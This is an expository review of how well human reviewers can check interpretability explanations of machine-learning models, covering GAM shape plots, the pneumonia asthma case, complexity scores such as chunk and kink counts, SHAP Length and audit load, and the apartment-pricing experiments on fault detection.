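# How well human reviewers can check interpretability explanations of AI models

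## What reviewers check in an explanation

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that produces explanations, which are human-readable descriptions of how an AI model reaches its outputs. An explanation may cover the whole model or a single output. A doctor, for example, might review an explanation of a model that predicts which patients will die, checking for anything that would do harm once a hospital starts using the model.

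Even a model with good accuracy on test data needs this review. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argued that explanations are needed because some requirements cannot be written down completely. Developers cannot list every situation in which a complex system may fail, and a notion such as fairness may be too abstract to encode. When developers cannot test for something directly, they can have a person read the model's reasoning and judge whether it is sound. Researchers disagree about how well people do this.

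### The objects under review

Four forms of explanation recur in experiments with human readers: shape plots, rule sets, decision trees and feature attributions.

Shape plots belong to the generalized additive model, or GAM, which predicts by adding up separate functions of single input features. Lou, Caruana and Gehrke (2012), in *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression*, called these shape functions. The graph of one is a shape plot, with the feature on the horizontal axis and its contribution to the prediction on the vertical axis. With a baseline written out, the formula is:

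g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₘ(xₘ)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, β₀ is the baseline, and each f is the shape function for one feature x. The link function g converts the expected outcome to a scale on which contributions add up. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, that scale is usually the log odds, ln(p/(1−p)). A shape function can bend in any way, but in a plain GAM the effect of one feature cannot depend on the value of another. Some versions, called GA2Ms, allow a limited number of such effects as functions of two features, which software draws as heat maps or contour maps. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that these two-feature functions are often too irregular for a practitioner to check against domain knowledge.

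A rule set is a list of if-then statements. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) showed participants a line that can be paraphrased as follows: if it is rainy and the customer is grumpy, or if the customer is calm, recommend dairy or vegetables. A decision tree applies such tests in sequence, following a branch after each one until it reaches an output.

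These forms can express the same content. Software usually divides a continuous feature into bins, which makes its shape function a step function. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) describes how to rewrite a GAM of this kind as a decision tree no deeper than the GAM's number of features, and the tree as a rule set. Rewriting can greatly change how much a reviewer has to read. Two features with ten bins each produce twenty steps across two plots, but up to a hundred leaves in a tree.

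A feature attribution scores how much each input feature contributed to one prediction. In a GAM, the scores are the values of the shape functions for that case. A neural network has no shape functions, so methods such as SHAP (based on Shapley values from game theory) and LIME estimate the scores afterwards. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) point out in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* that these methods only approximate what a model does.

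### The asthma rule

The best-known example of a successful review comes from Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. They trained a GA2M to predict pneumonia patients' risk of death, using records in which about one in ten patients had died. The full model adds up 56 terms, but two are enough to show the arithmetic.

The baseline is −2.197 in log odds, a risk of 10.0%. For a patient aged 86, the age function adds 0.35, which gives −1.847, or 13.6%. The asthma function contributes zero for patients without asthma and −0.30, an invented value, for patients with a history of it. If this patient has a history of asthma, the total falls to −2.147 and the predicted risk to 10.5%.

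According to the model, then, asthma lowers the patient's risk of death. The direction of that effect is real, and it was already known by 2015. In the mid-1990s, a large project compared ways of predicting pneumonia deaths so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, and 0.5 is chance. A less accurate rule-based system from the same project produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death.

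*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), reports that the team showed doctors the rule linking asthma to fewer pneumonia deaths. The doctors said the pattern was probably real, because asthmatics with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that produced the pattern.

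The team could have corrected the neural network's error on asthma, but it chose logistic regression because nobody could tell what else the network had learned. For example, if pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, the network might have recommended sending them home too.

The asthma pattern appeared again in the GA2M twenty years later, this time on a plot that a reviewer could delete or redraw. Changing the invented −0.30 to +0.30 would raise the example patient's risk to 17.6%. Caruana and colleagues also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk. Nobody had noticed this in the 1990s, and they suspected the same cause. The heart-rate plot also looked odd. Staff had entered normal values as zero, so the data held no rates between 40 and 120.

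This is the kind of fault a reviewer hopes to catch, but the case is thin evidence about reviewers in general. The people reading the plots had built the model and already knew about asthma, and a case study of the faults they noticed can't show how many they missed.

### Four questions in one

Whether people can check a model is four separate questions: whether they can read the explanation, use it to predict the model's output, tell whether the model is wrong, and tell whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it accurately describes what the model computes. People who can do one of these may not be able to do the others.

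A reviewer can see at a glance that the line in the asthma plot is lower for patients with a history of asthma than for those without. To predict the model's output, though, the reviewer has to combine the terms. The model puts an 86-year-old asthmatic at 10.5% risk, slightly above the 10.0% baseline, because the age function outweighs the asthma function. A reviewer who looked only at the asthma plot could read it correctly and still suppose that this patient's predicted risk was below average.

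A reviewer who adds up the numbers and gets 10.5% has understood the model, even if the true risk is 40%. The arithmetic would be just as easy if the label "asthma" were replaced by "feature 2", but then nobody would see anything to object to. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) argue more generally in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* that an explanation derived from a model can help people understand the model, but cannot help them see where it is wrong unless they bring knowledge of the task.

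Even with that knowledge, reviewers need to know a model's purpose to judge whether it is wrong. Caruana (2022), in slides for a talk, calls the original pneumonia model correct for actuarial use. An insurer wants to know how many asthmatic patients will die given the care they actually get. The negative term is right for that purpose, but it is dangerous when deciding whom to admit. An experimenter who scores reviewers on finding faults therefore has to decide beforehand what the model is for.

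A reviewer who spots a fault in an explanation also has to find out whether the model has it. The 1990s team read the asthma rule in the rule-based system and concluded that the neural networks had "certainly" learned it too. That was a sensible guess, since the training data contained the pattern, but the rule described a different model. A GAM avoids this problem because its plotted functions are the model's calculation. With an attribution, however, a negative score for asthma may reflect the network or an error in the estimate, and a score may look harmless even though the network does use the rule. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for language-processing models, distinguishes an explanation's usefulness to people from its accuracy about the model, and notes that accuracy can be very hard to measure for attributions.

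A plot can be entirely faithful to the model and still mislead about the world. Zhang and colleagues generated artificial data in which three features directly drove the outcome. One of the three was almost exactly the square of a fourth feature. A GAM given those three features had an average error of 0.528, and a GAM given the fourth feature in place of its near-square had an only slightly higher error of 0.539. Each model's plots describe that model perfectly, but the two sets of plots differ in which feature they show as important.

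### Tasks and measures

Experimenters turn these questions into tasks. Lage and colleagues used simulation, verification and counterfactual tasks, which test how well a person can work with an explanation. In a fourth task, fault detection, the person judges the model or the explanation itself. The two-term pneumonia model can illustrate all four tasks.

| Task | What the reviewer sees | Question | Correct answer |
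|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Both plots, the baseline, a patient aged 86 with asthma | What risk will the model give? | 10.5% |
| Verification | The same, with a stated output of 13.6% | Does the output fit the explanation? | No |
| Counterfactual | The same, with the output of 10.5% and a change: no asthma | Does the output change? | Yes, it rises to 13.6% |
| Fault detection | The plots and the model's purpose, choosing whom to admit | Is anything wrong? | Yes, the asthma term |

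Definitions of the counterfactual task vary. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask the person to work out which change would produce a desired output, which is harder than judging the effect of a given change.

Lage and colleagues used tasks about recommending food, in one version, or medicine, in the other, to imaginary aliens, so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. This isolates the skill of using an explanation. It also removes the kind of knowledge that made the asthma rule look suspicious, so results from such a design do not directly measure how well people detect faults.

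The simplest measures are accuracy, the share of answers that are correct, and response time, which Lage and colleagues measured in seconds from when the question appeared until the participant submitted an answer. Confidence is how sure reviewers say they are. Cognitive load is the mental effort a task demands, which researchers estimate from self-reports, time taken or memory performance. When several reviewers judge the same item, inter-rater agreement is the extent to which their verdicts match beyond chance. A common statistic for this is Krippendorff's alpha, which is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It equals 1 when reviewers agree fully and about 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. High agreement doesn't guarantee a right answer, since a whole panel can approve a bad term. Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020),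 in *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, measured accuracy, certainty and agreement separately when clinicians reviewed shape plots.

Measuring fault detection requires two further numbers. The hit rate is the share of real faults that a reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer flags by mistake. A test needs sound items as well as faulty ones, because otherwise a reviewer who flags everything gets full marks. Percent correct can mislead even when a test has equal numbers of each, as *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) shows with a memory experiment. One participant has a hit rate of 0.84 and a false-alarm rate of 0.16, and so scores 84%. Another has rates of 0.98 and 0.50, and scores 74%. The two are about equally good at telling the two kinds of item apart, but the second says yes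 more readily. The standard measure of that ability, d′, is the difference between the two rates after both are converted to standard-deviation units, and it is about 2 for both participants.

A reviewer who flags terms more readily also flags more sound ones by mistake. Suppose that three of the pneumonia model's 56 terms are faulty. A reviewer with the more cautious participant's rates would flag two or three of them, along with about eight of the 53 sound terms. A reviewer with the other participant's rates would almost certainly flag all three, along with about 26 sound terms.

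*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed applying this framework to people who oversee AI. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) adds that an overseer must have the relevant cue available, notice it and interpret it correctly. Review can fail at any of these points. Reviewers of the 1990s neural network had no asthma cue to see. A second model from Caruana and colleagues predicts hospital readmission with more than 4,000 terms, which makes the relevant cue hard to notice. Caruana and colleagues did not try to examine the whole model, and presented the six largest terms for each of three patients. The doctors who heard the asthma rule only had to interpret it, because someone had already picked it out for them.

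### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted the ways of evaluating explanations into three levels, which differ in cost and in how closely they resemble real use.

In functionally-grounded evaluation, the researcher computes a score from the explanation, such as the depth of a tree, instead of testing the explanation on people. *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (Kruschel, Bohlen and Rosenberger, 2024), for example, counts the peaks and valleys in a plot. The score is a proxy for how difficult people would find the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this method most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the type of model in question.

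In human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified task, such as simulation or choosing the better of two explanations. Participants can be laypeople, which keeps costs down and allows large samples. In application-grounded evaluation, experts, such as doctors making diagnoses, do the real task or a close version of it, and researchers measure whether the explanation helps them find more errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted these results compared with a demanding baseline, which is how much an explanation written by a human helps other people with the same task. Application-grounded evaluation tests whether the explanation serves its purpose, but it is slow and expensive.

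They also wanted the levels linked, so that a good computed score would reflect good performance in practice. Linking them requires experiments with people, which are rare. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched the literature with a professional librarian and found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. Only 253 contained terms suggesting that people had taken part in an evaluation, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, reported a human study of some kind. A keyword search will miss studies that describe their participants in unusual words, but even if the true number were four times as high, the share would be less than 3%.

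## The case for judging checkability by complexity

One view is that people can reliably check an explanation if it is simple enough, and that developers should therefore measure complexity and keep it below a limit. They would measure it with a complexity proxy, a score computed from the explanation alone.

On this view, complexity limits how well reviewers can check an explanation. Someone who cannot work through an explanation cannot vouch for it, however much they know about the subject. A simple explanation can still be hard to check. For example, reviewers could not find the faults in even a two-term model if its features had no names.

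### Memory, time and a single review

The psychological part of the argument goes back to *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956), which argued that two spans severely limit how much information people can take in, process and remember. The span of absolute judgment is the number of levels of a stimulus, such as the pitch of a tone, that a person can tell apart when they are presented one at a time. The span of immediate memory is the number of items a person can repeat straight after hearing them. Both spans are often near seven, but Miller suspected this was a "pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence", so the argument should not rest on that number.

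People stretch these limits by grouping items into chunks. The digits 1, 9, 4, 5, 2, 0, 0, 1 are eight items, but only two for a reader who sees them as the years 1945 and 2001. A good score should therefore count the groups a reader forms, not the individual items. This is hard to do from the explanation alone, because a cardiologist may see one familiar pattern where a layperson sees six separate facts. Reviewers don't need to memorize an explanation that is on the screen, but memory still limits how many intermediate results they can hold while combining plots.

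Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, defined transparency in terms of human capacity. A model is simulatable if a person can contemplate all of it at once. Lipton took this to mean that the person can use the input and the model's parameters to work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. If reading one value off a shape plot and adding it to a running total takes five seconds, the pneumonia model's 56 terms would take just under five minutes per patient, and the readmission model's more than 4,000 terms would take over five and a half hours. Lipton conceded that "reasonable" is subjective and could vary by several orders of magnitude, so the definition sets no cutoff.

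Lipton also distinguished the size of a model from the length of one calculation. A decision tree that puts every case through ten yes-or-no tests can contain 1,023 tests in total, leading to 1,024 leaves. A reviewer can work out one prediction by following ten tests, but may have to read all 1,023 to find a fault, since the faulty leaf could be anywhere.

Lipton therefore concludes that linear models, rule sets and decision trees are not interpretable by nature. A linear model with enough features or a deep enough tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. A developer who picks a GAM because it is checkable therefore also has to look at how big it is. Later work has taken up this idea. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats complexity as the main factor in simulatability, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of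 interpretable models, caps the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

The same comparison classes additive models differently, as decomposable, meaning that a person can examine each part separately even when the whole involves a lot of computation. This is a serious objection to Lipton's strict definition as a test of checkability, because the doctors who recognized the asthma pattern judged one rule without stepping through the rest of a model. Someone who favors complexity limits can accept this and ask for two limits, one that keeps each plot readable and one that keeps the number of plots small enough that somebody gets through them all.

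The total work matters less if reviewers do it only once. A GAM's shape plots are the same for every patient, so a team can review them and correct what is wrong before deployment. Each prediction has its own feature attribution, so a hospital that scores 10,000 patients gets 10,000 attributions to read. The team would have to repeat its review of the plots after retraining the model or giving it a new purpose. For example, reviewers would judge the asthma term differently for insurance than for hospital admission. Even a one-time review can be long, but developers can plan for its length if they know how complex the explanation will be.

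A computed score would help most during development, when a developer may train hundreds of candidate models, too many to test each one with human readers. Once experiments had linked a score to human performance, as Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted, software could apply it to every candidate with little effort. Kruschel and colleagues suggest that developers use such a score as they already use a loss function, the number that training is designed to reduce.

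The crudest scores measure size. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists several in an online overview of evaluation measures, including a tree's depth, its number of nodes or leaves, and the explanation's file size in bytes. Other scores count the operations a person needs to work out one prediction. None of these fits a shape plot well, because the plot shows a line that may be nearly straight or may zigzag across the page.

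### Counting visual chunks

*COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020) proposed a score for whole displays of shape plots. It drew on earlier research on graph reading, which found that people take longer to read a line graph the more often its trend changes, and longer still when the trend reverses. Reversals break the line into separate visual chunks, so a curve with n turning points has n + 1 chunks. For example, a curve that rises, falls and rises again has two turning points and three chunks.

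Their displays contained two other elements. A feature with a straight-line effect can have its own line graph, or it can appear as one bar in a chart that covers all such features, where the length of the bar gives the slope. (Abdul and colleagues drew the bars as "lollipops", thin lines with a dot at the end.) The score is a weighted sum:

cognitive load ∝ C + αL + βB

C is the total number of chunks in the curved graphs, L is the number of straight-line graphs, B is the number of bars, and α and β are the weights of a straight-line graph and a bar relative to one chunk. A feature that the display leaves out adds nothing to the complexity.

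To find the weights, Abdul and colleagues timed people reading a display that explained a model of Boston house prices. The display had 27 versions, which differed in the number of features (4, 8 or 12), the share of features with curved graphs (from none to all), and whether the remaining features appeared as straight-line graphs or bars. The researchers recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Of the 1,318 people who attempted the survey, 305 passed the screening, which included a test of chart reading. Each saw one version, which gave about eleven people per version. The researchers told participants to study and memorize the display, and warned them that it would disappear before the next questions. Reading time was the time until the participant moved on.

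The fitted equation is:

log(reading time) = 0.039C + 0.071L + 0.048B + other terms

The other terms are a constant and adjustments for the participant's age and accuracy of recall. Because the left side is a logarithm, each added element multiplies the reading time. If the logarithm is natural, one more chunk adds about 4% to the reading time, one more straight-line graph about 7%, and one more bar about 5%.

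In a display with ten chunks and four bars, the chunks contribute 10 × 0.039 = 0.39 and the bars 4 × 0.048 = 0.19, for a total of 0.58. The expected reading time is therefore e^0.58, or about 1.8, times the time predicted from the constant and the reader's characteristics alone. A developer can use the same arithmetic to compare designs. Replacing a three-chunk curve with a bar removes 0.117 and adds 0.048, which cuts the expected time by about 7%.

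Abdul and colleagues also report the weights in normalized form, with α = 1.83 and β = 0.686. The value of α agrees with the equation, since 0.071 divided by 0.039 is about 1.8. The value of β doesn't, since 0.048 divided by 0.039 is 1.23. The printed 0.686 is instead close to the ratio of a bar's weight to a straight-line graph's. The discrepancy matters because a bar looks easier to read than one chunk of a curve with the printed β, but harder with the fitted coefficients.

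The figure of 0.039 per chunk needs some care because it combines two coefficients from the original regression, 0.385 per curved graph and −0.073 per chunk. With the number of graphs held fixed, more chunks went with slightly shorter reading times. The number of chunks per graph hardly varied from roughly 3.4, so Abdul and colleagues counted each chunk as a constant 0.293 of a graph. This gives 0.293 × 0.385 − 0.073, or about 0.04 per chunk.

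The number of curved graphs was therefore mainly what slowed people down, and the coefficient spreads that slowdown over the chunks. The coefficient is a reasonable summary for displays whose curves have three or four chunks each, but it is poor evidence that adding a bend to a given curve makes people slower. Abdul and colleagues interpret the small added time per chunk as a sign that people process several chunks of a curve at once. This is plausible, but the experiment could not separate it from the effect of the fixed design. The full equation accounts for about a third of the variation in log reading time.

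Abdul and colleagues built the score to simplify explanations automatically. Their method, COGAM (Cognitive-GAM), starts from a GAM and drops the features that carry the least information about the outcome. It then straightens the functions that are already closest to a line and smooths the rest. Each combination of choices gives a model with its own accuracy and load. They searched these combinations on four datasets. On two, they found models about as accurate as the full GAM, with a load as low as that of a sparse linear model, which uses only a few straight-line effects. On another, lowering the load reduced accuracy.

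These results partly address the worry that complexity limits force developers to use worse models. Sometimes the extra bends contribute nothing, and a developer can remove them without making the model worse. But the score was calibrated on time spent memorizing, and in the comparison experiment that followed, participants using the display with the fewest curves did not give the best answers to counterfactual questions.

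### Counting kinks

Kruschel and colleagues studied single shape plots. They thought the number of visual chunks captured only one aspect of a plot's complexity, so they compared it with four other metrics. They trained three types of GAM on 20 real datasets to generate 1,120 plots, then chose 144 that covered a wide range of values on the candidate metrics. They removed feature names and other context from the plots and standardized the axes.

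Kruschel and colleagues recruited 83 people online and kept the 57 who answered all five questions correctly on a test about line graphs. These participants first practiced reading values off plots. They then ranked plots by mental effort, chose the more demanding plot in each of eight pairs, and rated 32 plots on a nine-point scale from very, very low to very, very high mental effort. At least 12 people rated each plot, and the researchers used the average rating as the plot's perceived cognitive load.

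They fitted a separate straight line to predict these averages from each metric. The fits improved when they replaced each metric M with ln(1 + M), so that each additional unit has less effect as the metric grows.

| Metric | What it measures | Variance explained, raw | Variance explained, after log transform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of kinks | Local maxima and minima | 73.2% | 86.4% |
| Visual chunks | Stretches between reversals of the trend | 69.1% | 85.7% |
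| Graph length | Total length of the line | 61.2% | 69.4% |
| Polynomial degree | Lowest degree of polynomial that approximates the curve well | 57.5% | 73.5% |
| Average kink distance (inverted) | How closely kinks follow one another | 48.4% | 69.5% |

The kink count did best, and it gives a formula that anyone can apply to a plot:

perceived load = 1.724 + 1.377 × ln(1 + number of kinks)

Kruschel and colleagues illustrate the formula with three plots of the same feature, each from a different type of GAM. The plots have 6, 4 and 50 kinks, and their complexity scores are 4.40, 3.94 and 7.14. The first two scores are so close that the researchers would choose between those models on accuracy. They suggest the third plot may be too complex to work with, but this is their own judgment, since the study did not ask anyone to check a model.

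Kinks and chunks look nearly the same by definition. Kruschel and colleagues count a kink wherever the function switches between rising and falling, while Abdul and colleagues' chunks divide the plot by its trend, so a line with three turning points has three kinks and four chunks. But if the chunk count were always the kink count plus one, the raw fits would be identical, because adding a constant to a metric shifts a straight line without changing how well it fits. The fits were 73.2% and 69.1%, so the difference between the two counts must vary from plot to plot. This is probably because of how the software handles flat steps and tiny wiggles, which may or may not count as a reversal of the trend. After the log transform, the gap in fit is under one percentage point, so the choice of metric makes little practical difference on these plots.

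The ranking and pairing tasks also tested the formula, and its count of a plot's kinks, or bends, predicted one person's sense of effort almost as well as the average rating from all participants did. In pairs, the kink count matched the participant's choice 75.4% of the time, contradicted it 15.6% of the time, and tied in the remaining 9%. The average rating matched individual choices 80.3% of the time, which suggests how much room the formula had to improve. In rankings, the kink count correlated with participants' orderings about as well as the average rating did (0.755 and 0.760, where 1 is perfect agreement).

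This is the best evidence that a score can replace a user study, at least for measuring perceived effort. Whether effort matters for checking is less certain. Kruschel and colleagues mention a preliminary analysis in which plots with higher predicted load also led more participants to misread values. They acknowledge that cognitive load is not a direct measure of interpretability, and that they showed plots one at a time and without context. A reviewer of a real model, by contrast, reads many labeled plots and judges whether each makes sense.

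The two formulas also differ in the shape of the effect. In Kruschel and colleagues' formula, going from one kink to two adds 0.56 points of perceived load, while going from eleven to twelve adds 0.11. In Abdul and colleagues' equation, each extra chunk multiplies reading time by the same factor, so later chunks add more seconds than earlier ones. Both results can hold, since one outcome is a rating on a scale that stops at nine and the other is time, but they would lead a developer to different choices. Minimizing total perceived load across all plots favors putting many kinks into one plot that is already messy, because each extra kink adds less load there. The reading-time equation gives no reason to do this.

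A score can be calibrated on correct answers as well as on effort and time. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) used a survey that gave people mathematical formulas and asked multiple-choice questions about their output, which is a simulation task, and about how a formula behaves when one variable changes within an interval. The answers were then used to learn a score for how interpretable a formula is. Correct answers are more relevant to the position than effort or time, because a limit on reliable checking has to concern whether reviewers are right. However, the survey did not test fault detection.

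### Scores for feature attributions

Chunks and kinks exist only on plots, so a developer who wants to compare a GAM with a decision tree or a neural network needs a score that applies to all three. Feature attributions provide one way to get such a score, since methods such as SHAP can produce them for any model.

*Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) defines complexity as how evenly an attribution spreads over the features. It first takes the absolute value of each feature's score and divides it by the total, which gives shares that add up to one. If the share of feature i is pᵢ, the complexity is the entropy of the shares:

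complexity = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

An attribution that gives all the importance to one feature has zero complexity, measured as entropy. Complexity is highest, at ln d, when all d features matter equally. If five features have shares of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01, the complexity is 1.17, about the same as for 3.2 equally important features.

*Measuring Model Understandability by means of Shapley Additive Explanations* (Mariotti, Alonso-Moral and Gatt, 2022) presents a more direct measure, SHAP Length, which is the number of features needed to account for nearly all of a prediction. *Navigating the Landscape of Explainable AI* (Mariotti, 2023), a set of slides, defines it in steps. The explanation mass of a group of features is the total size of their Shapley values, and the group's completeness is its share of the mass of all features. SHAP Length at 98% is the size of the smallest group that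 is at least 98% complete. In the example above, the three largest features cover 95% of the mass and the four largest cover 99%, so the SHAP Length at 98% is four. Averaging over many predictions gives a score for the model. A companion measure, SHAP Interaction Length, applies the same idea to interactions between features.

SHAP Length is appealing because it puts different kinds of model on one scale. Mariotti's slides use it to compare trees with linear models on Boston house prices, which counting leaves or coefficients could not do fairly. The evidence that it measures understandability is indirect. Mariotti and colleagues compared it with other computed metrics but did not calibrate it on people's accuracy or speed. The slides show that it rises with the number of nodes and leaves in a tree.

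SHAP Length can also give a complicated model the lowest possible score. A tree that tests only the patient's age, but at a hundred different cutoffs, has a SHAP Length of one for every patient. So does a single straight line, which is easier to read. Entropy has the same flaw, because both measures reflect how many features a reader must consider but not what the model does with them.

### Audit load and complexity budgets

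The most recent scores go back to counting the contents of the model. In August 2026, Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Learning Auditable Classifier Models*, defined three measures of audit load, the amount a reviewer has to inspect:

- Model units are the nonzero coefficients in the final model.
- Model inspection units are the conditions a reviewer must read to audit the complete model.
- Instance inspection units are the conditions the model consults for one prediction, averaged over test cases.

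A decision tree's complexity can be measured by its number of leaves, the number of tests summed over the paths to every leaf, or the number of tests on a single path. For a tree with four leaves, each reached by two tests, these measures are four, eight and two. The last two closely follow Lipton's distinction between the size of a model and the length of one calculation.

Krishnamoorthy used them to compare six types of model on twelve clinical datasets. The first, a new method called RPTE, builds a few shallow trees, never uses the same input feature in more than one tree, and adds up one contribution from each. The second, RuleFit, adds up weighted if-then rules. The third, the explainable boosting machine (EBM), is a widely used implementation of the GA2M. The other three combine large numbers of trees and are not designed to be readable.

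| Model | Model inspection units, mean | Model inspection units, median | Instance inspection units, mean | AUC, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPTE | 72 | 37 | 30.0 | 0.830 |
| RuleFit | 78 | 68 | 78.1 | 0.831 |
| XGBoost | 1,773 | 1,034 | 279.2 | 0.838 |
| LightGBM | 3,244 | 1,245 | 317.5 | 0.836 |
| Random forest | 8,759 | 4,844 | 341.7 | 0.837 |
| EBM | 13,597 | 514 | 28.7 | 0.853 |

The EBM is the most accurate model. It has the highest mean load for a full audit and the lowest for a single prediction, so whether it counts as checkable depends on whether the reviewer has to approve the whole model or one decision. Its mean full-audit load is far above the median largely because it needed 145,155 units on one dataset with 178 features.

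The totals are large because the measure counts every bin of every feature. On a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, the EBM had 12,593 inspection units, or more than 400 per feature. A person looking at the shape plots does not read 400 steps one by one. If a plot had four kinks, Kruschel and colleagues' formula would put its perceived load at 3.94, a little below the middle of the scale. The same model can therefore be far too complex to check by one proxy and manageable by another. Before setting a limit, a developer has to decide which proxy describes what reviewers actually do.

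Two models with the same number of inspection units can also differ in how hard they are to check. In a RuleFit model of crab measurements, Krishnamoorthy found two rules that each covered 38 training cases, 36 of which were covered by both. One rule had a weight of −1.23 and the other +0.17. Someone reading either rule alone would misjudge how the model treats those crabs unless they noticed the overlap and added the weights. RPTE avoids much of this problem by keeping each feature in one tree, but the number of inspection units does not reflect that difference.

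With these measures, a developer can limit the inspection load in advance. RPTE's inspection units cannot exceed the number of trees × the maximum leaves per tree × the maximum tests per path, plus any inputs that enter the sum directly. With the default limits of 10 trees, 12 leaves and 8 tests, the maximum is 960 plus the direct inputs. Trained models usually have far fewer units. On a heart disease dataset, RPTE had 75 units and XGBoost had 1,247. Krishnamoorthy argues that a person can read the RPTE model completely, while checking the XGBoost model requires automated tools.

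A month earlier, *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) had turned such a limit into a policy. The developer sets a budget for the number of components in the model. A component may be an original feature, a pattern of one or two conditions, or a term that combines two features. The training procedure ranks the candidates and keeps only as many as the budget allows. An organization could set the budget to the number of components it can audit, so that a person reviews every one that remains.

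On 40 datasets, two versions of this method used about 120 components on average, compared with 1,708 for XGBoost and 3,273 for an EBM. Their mean AUCs were 0.905 and 0.911, compared with 0.917 for XGBoost and 0.919 for the EBM. This evidence suggests that a budget reduces accuracy slightly. For many uses, that would be a good trade if reviewers competently checked the 120 components.

Neither 2026 paper tested this on people. Krishnamoorthy writes that inspection units leave out how hard each condition is to understand and how well the reviewer knows the field. Krishnamoorthy adds that studies with experts are needed to show whether lower counts improve review time or decisions. The paper on budgets likewise calls its component count an approximation of audit load. It notes that a RuleFit rule typically contains three or four conditions, so a reviewer with 131 RuleFit rules has more to read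 than one with 120 of the new method's patterns, despite the similar totals.

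## The case that understanding an explanation is not enough to find faults

A second view is that reviewers must be able to follow an explanation, but that following it is not enough to find faults. On this view, a developer may be able to infer from a low complexity score that people can predict a model's outputs, but not whether they will notice a bad one.

As the pneumonia example showed, a reader can work out a model's output without asking whether it is right. To notice a mistake, the reader has to compare the output with something outside the model, and a clear explanation could hinder that comparison. It may draw the reader's attention away from the case. It may also raise trust, because a reader who repeats the model's calculation and gets the same figure can mistake this for checking that the figure is right.

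If this is right, simplifying an explanation could improve simulation while leaving fault detection unchanged or even making it worse.

### Pricing apartments with the model in view

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018) tested this with four preregistered experiments on 3,800 laypeople in the United States, recruited on Mechanical Turk. Participants estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression model.

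All participants saw the same eight features of each apartment, including the number of bedrooms and bathrooms and the square footage. Some had a model that used only bathrooms and square footage, and others had one that used all eight features. Within each of these groups, some participants saw the model's coefficients (the "clear" versions), while others saw only which features it used (the "black-box" versions). The researchers constrained the models so that their rounded predictions matched on the apartments used for comparison, so these four groups differed only in how the model was presented. A fifth group had no model.

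The two-feature model was simple enough to work out by hand:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

In the first experiment, 1,250 participants practiced on ten apartments and then priced twelve new ones. For each new apartment, participants with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the selling price. The first ten new apartments were ordinary. Apartment 12 was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula gives $1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000, which participants saw rounded to $1.5 million. The same apartment with one bathroom would come to $816,000.

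The exact size of this mistake is unknown because an invented apartment has no real selling price. Apartment 11, a real 750-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, gives some idea of it. It sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model predicted $1.19 million.

Simple explanations worked best for simulation, the task of guessing a model's predictions. Participants who saw the two-feature model's coefficients made the smallest errors, and those who saw all eight coefficients made the largest, doing worse than participants who saw no coefficients. The gap between the smallest and largest errors was $129,000, about 11% of the average selling price.

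Simulating the model better didn't lead people to follow it more closely, even though following it would have helped. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues report that, on the ten ordinary apartments, participants without a model missed the real price by $331,000 on average, while those with a model missed by $232,000 to $248,000, depending on the version. The two-feature model's average error was about $178,000 before rounding, so participants lost accuracy by departing from it. Yet those with the small clear model stayed no closer to its predictions than those with the large black-box model (p = 0.5, the probability of a gap at least this large if the presentation had no effect). The researchers chose a sample size that gave them an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference, so they could have missed a smaller one.

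On apartment 12, participants who saw the model's coefficients gave prices closer to its inflated price than those who did not (p = 0.003). The group with the small, clear model gave an average price of $1.48 million, the closest to the model's price among the four groups. The researchers had expected clear models to help people catch the mistake.

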